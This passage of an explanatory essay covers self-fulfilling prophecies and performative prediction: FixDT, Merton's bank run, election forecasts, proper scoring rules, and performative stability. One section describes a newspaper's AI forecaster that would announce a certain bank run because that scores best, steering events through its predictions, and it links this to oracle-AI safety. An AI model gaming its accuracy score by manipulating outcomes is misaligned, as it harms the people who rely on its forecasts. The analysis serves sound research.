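She could also experiment. With a weight of 0.7 on the false hypothesis, her overall function gives a chance of 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475 at a credence of 0.5. If she could somehow hold a credence of 0.5 for one afternoon, the pill would work, and the weight of the false hypothesis would fall to about 0.37. She would then have a good fixed point at about 0.77 and could learn the rest without further experiments.

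FixDT forbids this, because 0.5 isn't a fixed point of her overall function. By her own calculation, her credence should be 0.475, which is only slightly lower, but Reaber would say that a small known error is no less irrational than a large one. Demski points out that an agent who never breaks the epistemic constraint can experiment only with fixed points it already believes in, so it can't confirm one it had ruled out.

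A commenter on *FixDT* doubts that this is a special problem. Perhaps, the commenter suggests, doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes would suspend the laws of physics and create utopia. People could test this, but they never will, because they keep doing what they think is best. The commenter thinks an agent stays ignorant of a good fixed point for the same reason. Demski accepts the comparison for someone who would never try the handstand. He says the difficulty may be "just the way it is", and that it counts against FixDT only in the sense that one would be happier without the difficulty.

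Demski himself draws a similar comparison with futarchy, in which a government uses betting markets to forecast the results of each possible policy and adopts the one with the best forecast. Bets on rejected policies are void. Someone who dislikes a policy can therefore bet a large sum that it would be a disaster. The government rejects the policy, the bettor gets the money back, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The hypothesis *c*/2 blocks the good fixed point in the same way and at no more risk. Demski thinks the best remedy for the betting version may be the decision markets designed by Caspar Oesterheld, but he has no specific proposal for combining them with FixDT.

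Research on games confirms that learners can get trapped in false beliefs even when their beliefs affect the world only through their actions. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies* (2020) studies players who don't know what determines their payoffs and update their beliefs as they play. They eventually settle on beliefs that correctly predict the payoffs of the strategies they are using, and on strategies that are best given those beliefs. But the beliefs can still be false, and some of the players might want to play differently if they knew the truth. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (2021) adds that players who start with such a false belief keep it, so if one exists, there is no outcome that players are sure to reach from every starting point.

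The trap is ordinary, but it is harder to escape when it concerns beliefs. A diner who thinks a new restaurant is probably bad can eat there once to check, without first changing her mind. But the patient can't test the effect of confidence while she remains doubtful, because she would have to become confident to test it.

She could get around this by having a hypnotist make her certain of a cure. She estimates that this certainty would give her a 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 chance of being cured, so the session is worth its price even if she ignores what she might learn. A cure would lower the weight she gives the false hypothesis to about 0.54, which is low enough for a good fixed point to exist. But a version of FixDT that also required her future credences to be fixed points would rule out the session, since she now expects that the hypnotist would leave her overconfident.

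The commenter is more hopeful about exploring within the rules. An agent can learn about one fixed point from what happens at others, and as its opinions change, new credences become fixed points that it may try. It can even detect a repelling fixed point from results on either side of it. If A happens less often than expected at a credence of 0.4 and more often than expected at 0.6, and the function is continuous, there must be a fixed point in between. The agent can approach it by reversing its usual corrections. This would work for the urn if the agent comes to regard credences near 0.4 and 0.6 as fixed points at some stage. It wouldn't help the patient who puts 0.7 on the false hypothesis, because she has only one fixed point to try and learns nothing there.

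They also disagree about whether an agent could stay at a repelling fixed point after finding it. Demski thinks a hypothesis that holds the agent there makes no reliable gain and eventually runs out of influence, and he describes such points as draining willpower. The commenter replies that rival hypotheses lose weight there because their predictions are wrong. The reply is right if the agent is exactly at the fixed point. If the credence and chance are both 0.5, a rival that predicts 0.6 has its weight multiplied by 1.2 when A happens and by 0.8 when it doesn't, so after one of each it has 0.96 of its original weight. But Demski is worried about getting to the fixed point and staying there, because any small error near it tends to grow.

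### A sketch of a learning result

Another comment on *FixDT* sketches how an agent could learn what it controls if it chooses only among attracting fixed points. The agent watches two switches, A and B, each of which can be up or down. It knows that one of them responds to its credences and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but not which is which. If its credence that the responsive switch will be up is *x*, the chance is

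*f*(*x*) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2*x* − 1).

This function has attracting fixed points at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at 0.5. If the agent gives weight *a* to the hypothesis that A is the responsive switch, its overall probability that A is up is *a* × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *a*)/2. The highest fixed point of this expression is 1/2 + 1/2 × *a*^1.5. The table assumes that the agent wants both switches up.

| Weight on "A responds" | Credence that A will be up | Credence that B will be up |
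|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At first the agent has a credence of 0.68 that each switch will be up. If A is the responsive switch, it will be up about 85% of the time and B about half the time. The agent soon notices the difference and puts more weight on A being the responsive one. This raises its credence that A will be up, which makes A respond more strongly. The agent ends up controlling A and treating B as a 50/50 chance.

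The commenter contrasts this with the response *f*(*x*) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (2*x* − 1)³, which has the same three fixed points, but with 0.5 attracting and the other two repelling. If the agent has any doubt about which switch responds, the fixed points at 0 and 1 disappear, leaving only 0.5. There, both hypotheses predict that both switches will behave like fair coins, so the agent can never find out which one it could have controlled.

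This is a good reason to expect some positive results, and it gives a precise sense in which repelling fixed points are harder to learn. But it is only a sketch for two hypotheses, neither of which resembles *c*/2. A hypothesis like *c*/2 with enough weight could still remove the good fixed points before the agent had learned anything. The commenter also notes that any full proof would need a version of FixDT for repeated choices, which Demski's post doesn't spell out.

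Logical induction, an algorithm that improves its probabilities over time, is a natural setting for such a proof. Demski has it in mind when he imagines an agent choosing fixed points again and again. *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes new work on when one such learner can trust another, much of it still unchecked by its human contributors. The work ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, which are listed there as one of the gaps between the model and reality.

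## Public predictions that bring about what they predict

A forecast can come true because other people hear it and change what they do, whereas a patient's expectation can cure her headache even if nobody else knows about it. The dependence function also describes public forecasts. Let *r* be the probability a forecaster announces for an event, and let *f*(*r*) be the chance of the event once people have reacted. The announcement is correct exactly when *r* is a fixed point of *f*, meaning *f*(*r*) = *r*.

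### Merton's bank run

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, quotes his definition: a false view of a situation leads to new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". Merton illustrated this with an invented bank in 1932, which is sound and could easily repay its customers on a normal day. Then an unusually large crowd happens to turn up, and, as *The Sociology Everyone Knows* (2019) recounts, the sight of it makes people fear that the bank is in trouble. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at the same time.

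Merton called this a "reign of error" because people can cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right all along. The bank did fail as they predicted, but it was sound when they began to worry.

One depositor's fear can't bring down a bank, so her dependence function is nearly flat, unlike that of a patient taking a sugar pill. If everyone else is withdrawing their money, the bank will fail whatever she thinks, and she is right to expect it. A forecaster whom all the depositors trust has much more influence, because her announcement changes many people's expectations at once.

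### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public election forecast can be correct if the forecast itself may sway voters. A forecast that a candidate will do well may win her votes (a bandwagon effect), but so may a forecast that she will do badly (an underdog effect).

Suppose a private poll puts a candidate at 48%, the share she would get if the forecaster published a neutral 50%. With a bandwagon effect, each point below 50 in the published forecast *r* lowers her share by 0.4 points, so she gets 48 + 0.4(*r* − 50). If the forecaster publishes 48%, she gets 47.2%, and the forecast is wrong. A correct forecast must equal the share she gets after it is published, so *r* = 28 + 0.4*r*, which gives about 46.7%. With an equally strong underdog effect, her share is 48 − 0.4(*r* − 50), and the correct forecast is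 about 48.6%.

Herbert Simon answered Grunberg and Modigliani's question in the same year. By Brouwer's theorem, a correct forecast exists whenever the result changes continuously with the forecast, and Simon argued that the result normally does. This is plausible for a large electorate because voters differ in how much it takes to change their minds, so a slightly different forecast should change only a few votes.

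But the forecaster has to be able to publish a number. If she can forecast only a win or a loss, and the candidate would get 49% of the vote after a forecast of a win and 51% after a forecast of a loss, either forecast would be false.

A strong bandwagon effect can also make more than one forecast correct. Suppose the candidate gets 53% if the forecast puts her at 50% or more, and 45% otherwise. Forecasts of 45% and 53% are then both correct, and the forecaster decides the election by choosing between them. Reaber suggests that an honest forecaster who likes the candidate should presumably publish the higher figure, unless saying nothing would help the candidate more. If no forecast would be correct, he advises an honest forecaster to keep quiet. A patient can't solve her problem by keeping quiet, because her pill's effect depends on what she thinks.

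*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) offers another solution, which is to make a separate forecast for each decision that could follow. Its example is a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. In a simplified version, the government acts exactly when the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and its measures always work. Every forecast is then wrong. The forecaster can instead say that there will be many infections without the measures and few with them. Both statements are correct, because the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures separately for different levels of pollution.

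Conditional forecasts are useful to a government choosing a policy, but they would be less useful to Merton's depositors. It is true that the bank will fail if everyone withdraws, but the depositors want to know whether everyone will withdraw.

### Why rewarding accuracy can reward dishonesty

Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may have reason to announce something else. The usual way to encourage honesty is to pay her by a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under such a rule, she expects to do best by announcing what she believes if her announcement doesn't affect the event.

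Suppose a doctor announces the chance *r* that the weaker sugar pill will work, and her patients believe her, so the true chance becomes *f*(*r*) = 0.2 + 0.6*r*. Her expected Brier scores are the same as those of a patient choosing a credence. She gets 0.25 for announcing 0.5, the only honest announcement, and 0.20 for announcing 0 or 1, where the true chances are 0.2 and 0.8. The honest announcement scores worst because the extreme ones make the outcome more predictable. She can therefore improve her score equally by promising a certain cure or by announcing certain failure, even though announcing failure leaves most of her patients ill.

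A patient who knew her true chance of a cure couldn't stay certain of being cured. But the doctor can announce a probability of 1 while privately believing it is 0.8, because the patients respond only to what she announces.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can give experts a reason to manipulate events in this way. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, then showed that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any fixed point that leaves some uncertainty, they construct a dependence function that has only that fixed point, but under which the rule rewards a different announcement more.

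Their construction begins with a case like Greaves's Leap, where every announcement is honest but, under the Brier score, announcements near 0 and 1 score better than an announcement of 0.5. Suppose that something pulls every chance slightly towards 0.5, so that 0.5 becomes the only fixed point. An announcement near 1 is then not quite honest, but if the pull is weak enough, it still scores better than an announcement of 0.5.

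They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best announcement for a randomly chosen smooth dependence function is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1. The Brier score shows why. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

*r* − *f*(*r*) = *f*′(*r*)(*r* − 1/2),

where *f*′(*r*) is the slope of the dependence function. The left side is the amount by which the forecaster exaggerates. It is zero only if her announcement has no influence at that point or if *r* is exactly 1/2. At any other fixed point, she can gain by moving slightly away. A small exaggeration costs her almost nothing, because the score squares the error, but it makes the outcome more predictable in proportion to its size.

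For example, suppose a critic's forecast that a film will succeed brings in some viewers, so that *f*(*r*) = 0.6 + 0.2*r*. The honest forecast is 0.75, with an expected score of 0.188. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.83, which makes the true chance 0.77 and lowers the expected score to 0.183. A critic who gives that forecast exaggerates by almost 7 percentage points for a very small gain. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the exaggeration is never more than half the steepest slope of *f*, so a forecaster with little influence can't gain by exaggerating much.

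Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 random dependence functions. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy models, so we can't use that figure to estimate how dishonest real forecasters would be, but the simulations show that the problem isn't limited to a few contrived functions.

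### A predictor that steers events

In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The dependence function is

*f*(*r*) = *r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table compares these with an announcement that a run is certain.

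| Announced chance of a run | True chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The last announcement has the best score. So if the newspaper chose the announcement with the best expected accuracy, it would tell readers that a run was certain, which would very probably cause one, even though it could have given a correct forecast of 0.1.

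This matters for proposals to build "oracle AI", a system that makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Some researchers hope that such a system would be safer than one that acts in the world. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a prediction machine whose developers worry that it might learn to steer events through its predictions. The bank example shows that a system could do this just by choosing announcements for how accurate they would turn out to be, taking into account the announcements' own effects. It wouldn't need any interest in banks or hostility to people.

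### Scoring rules that favour honest forecasts

A client who hires a forecaster could try a different scoring rule. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance is *p*, with higher scores now being better. Let *g* be the slope of *G*, and *g*′ the rate at which that slope changes. For any smooth proper scoring rule with two outcomes, the best announcement between 0 and 1 then satisfies

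*r* − *f*(*r*) = *f*′(*r*) × *g*(*r*)/*g*′(*r*).

For the Brier score, *g*/*g*′ is *r* − 1/2, which gives the earlier formula. To keep the exaggeration small, the client needs a rule for which *g*/*g*′ is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use the exponential rule *g*(*r*) = e^(*Kr*), for which *g*/*g*′ = 1/*K*, so a larger *K* means less exaggeration. If the slope of *f* is at most 1, setting *K* to 100 limits the exaggeration to 0.01. When there are only two outcomes, a client who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can therefore get forecasts as close to honest as she likes.

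The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With *K* = 100, a small misstatement lowers the forecaster's score about 17 million times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human expert would have to risk millions of dollars in the first case and a few cents in the second, and an AI system trained this way might learn very little about events with a chance near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such small errors has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

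When several honest forecasts are available, the rule also rewards the forecaster most for either the highest or the lowest, depending on which outcome the client treats as the first. In the bank example, the client could choose the first outcome so that the rule rewards a forecast of 0.1 more than one of 0.9.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small for every dependence function with a given limit on its slope. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the smallest error a client can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence. So in a three-candidate race, changing the scoring rule alone can't solve the problem.

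Boeken and colleagues suggest penalizing only the error, not the unpredictability. This requires several comparable cases. Suppose the doctor makes the same announcement *r* to *n* patients, and a fraction *q* of them recover. Her penalty is

(*q* − *r*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1).

The first term compares her announcement with what happened. The second corrects for luck, since *q* will rarely equal the true chance exactly. On average, the penalty equals the squared difference between her announcement and the true chance. It is 0.04 if she announces 0 or 1, but 0 if she announces 0.5, so honesty is now her best choice. Every fixed point has an expected penalty of 0, so if there are several, she gains nothing by steering people from one to another. The method needs at least two cases, so it works for pills but not for an election that happens only once.

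Conditional forecasts don't remove the problem if the client still scores them with the ordinary Brier score. Suppose a client can choose between two projects, with success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, and will choose whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, he chooses the first, and her expected score is 0.25 (lower is better). If she falsely rates the first at only 0.2, he chooses the second, and her honest forecast for that project has an expected score of about 0.19. Her false forecast is never tested because the first project isn't carried out. Boeken and colleagues discuss paying her partly according to how well the chosen project turns out, so that she has a reason to recommend the better one.

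### Performative stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the current terms for this subject in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge him more interest, which makes him more likely to default.

Their theory covers statistical models that make predictions about many people at once. Let θ be the settings of a model, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those settings. Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's loss on a data point *z*, which is the penalty for its error on that point.

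- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that it would itself produce. It minimizes the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *D*(θ).
- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model has produced. If θ* is the stable model, it minimizes the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *D*(θ*).

When a forecast is a single probability scored with the Brier score, it is stable if it is a fixed point and optimal if it has the best expected score. The doctor's stable forecast is 0.5, while her optimal forecasts are 0 and 1. The film critic's stable forecast is 0.75, and his optimal one is about 0.83. Stability corresponds to Konek and Levinstein's test for states of belief, which holds the chances fixed, and optimality corresponds to the accuracy rule, which lets them change.

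Companies often fit a model to recent data and retrain it when its predictions get worse. Each time, they treat the data as given, so the process can settle only on a stable model. In the doctor's case, each retraining replaces *r* with *f*(*r*), which brings her announcement closer to 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining always converges to a single stable model. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, its slope must change at a rate of at most β, and the data must change by at most ε for each unit of change in the model, with ε less than γ/β. For one probability and the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so the slope of *f* must stay between −1 and 1. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. In the simplified Covid example, it would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

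Retraining can also take a long time. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the strength of the feedback approaches the limit. With a slope of 0.6, the doctor gets from 0.9 to within 0.01 of her fixed point in 8 rounds. If the slope were 0.95 and the fixed point were still 0.5, she would need 72 rounds. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, people in practice stop retraining when the updates become small enough. But with a slope of 0.95, an update of 0.001 means the forecast was 0.02 away from the fixed point before the update.

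In the bank example, the slope at 0.6 is above 1, so 0.6 is a repelling fixed point. A newspaper that starts at 0.59 and keeps correcting its forecast ends up near 0.1, while one that starts at 0.61 ends up near 0.9. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the second newspaper has made a bank run likely through its effect on readers, although no one chose that outcome.

Prediction markets, in which people bet on events, also tend towards honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point. A small trader can't profit by moving the whole market to a more predictable outcome, so she corrects the errors she sees.

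### Stability without a single stable forecast

More recent work drops the assumption that people respond gradually. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from public schools in Wisconsin, the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. A school can easily check whether a prediction is below the cutoff because the prediction is a number on a computer, whereas Reaber doubted that anyone could measure a credence exactly enough to create such a jump.

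When people's responses change abruptly as predictions change, there may be no stable model. Even when one exists, it can be extremely hard to find if predictions strongly influence people. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster choose at random from several models. They prove that this mixture becomes stable if the models come from a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss is eventually at least as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Their proof assumes nothing about how people respond.

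Suppose an event happens exactly when the announced chance is below one half. A forecaster could start at 0.5 and then always announce the fraction of past rounds in which the event happened. The event doesn't happen at 0.5, so she announces 0. It then happens, so she returns to 0.5. Her later announcements are 1/3, 0.5, 2/5, 0.5, 3/7 and so on, with those below 0.5 rising toward it. The event happens half the time, and in the long run no fixed announcement would have scored noticeably better on the same results.

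This guarantee is useful for preventing runaway feedback, but less useful for knowing what will happen next. The forecasts are right on average, but each one gives the wrong probability for its own case, because the event always happens after a forecast of 0.4 and never after a forecast of 0.5. Anyone who knows this can predict the event perfectly from each announcement.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects the theory to the worry that repeatedly training language models on generated text will make their output less varied.

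### Choosing or shading a public forecast

Demski imagines a news network that reports which banks are likely to collapse and knows that its reports can cause or prevent runs. The network reports as accurately as it can, and if more than one report would be accurate, it chooses the one that leads to the fewest runs. This is FixDT applied to public forecasts. With the newspaper's dependence function, the network would announce a 0.1 chance of a run.

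The network then finds that there are always about 5% more runs than it forecasts. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, and if it raises its forecast to 105, there are about 110. As its reporters keep correcting the forecast upwards, the number of runs keeps rising. A forecast of no runs might also be accurate, but it would be a repelling fixed point, meaning that small errors would grow.

Its executives therefore ask the reporters to publish 10% less than their honest estimate. When the honest estimate is 100, the network publishes 90, and viewers respond with about 94.5 runs. If it does this every time, the number of runs falls. But viewers may notice that the forecasts are always too low, or hear about the policy from an employee. Once they know, they read a forecast of 90 as 100 and respond with 105 runs, as before. The network could reduce its figures further, but viewers could learn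 to correct for that too.

The dependence function for a trusted forecaster may stop applying once people learn that she exaggerates, because they respond to what they think her forecasts mean and can correct for the exaggeration. This is less of a problem for a private believer. A scanner that responds to a patient's credence will respond to the higher figure if a hypnotist has raised it. Demski points out, however, that this depends on how the world detects a person's probabilities, since the detection might also correct for a bias.

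Announcing 1 gave the doctor an expected score of 0.20 because her patients believed her. Suppose they find out that she always announces 1, so they ignore her and work out the fixed point for themselves. They then expect a 0.5 chance of recovery, which makes their actual chance 0.5. Announcing 1 now gives her an expected score of 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 she would have got by being honest.

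The network can choose among honest forecasts without hiding how it chooses. It could tell its viewers that it always picks the accurate forecast with the fewest bank runs, and they would have no reason to adjust the figure, because a forecast of 0.1 will be correct if they believe it. The network still needs their trust, because if depositors suspect that others will ignore the forecast and withdraw their money, they have reason to withdraw too, and 0.1 will be too low. But if they expect one another to believe it, the forecast gives them a good reason to think that the others will leave their money in the bank, which the depositors in Merton's story lacked.
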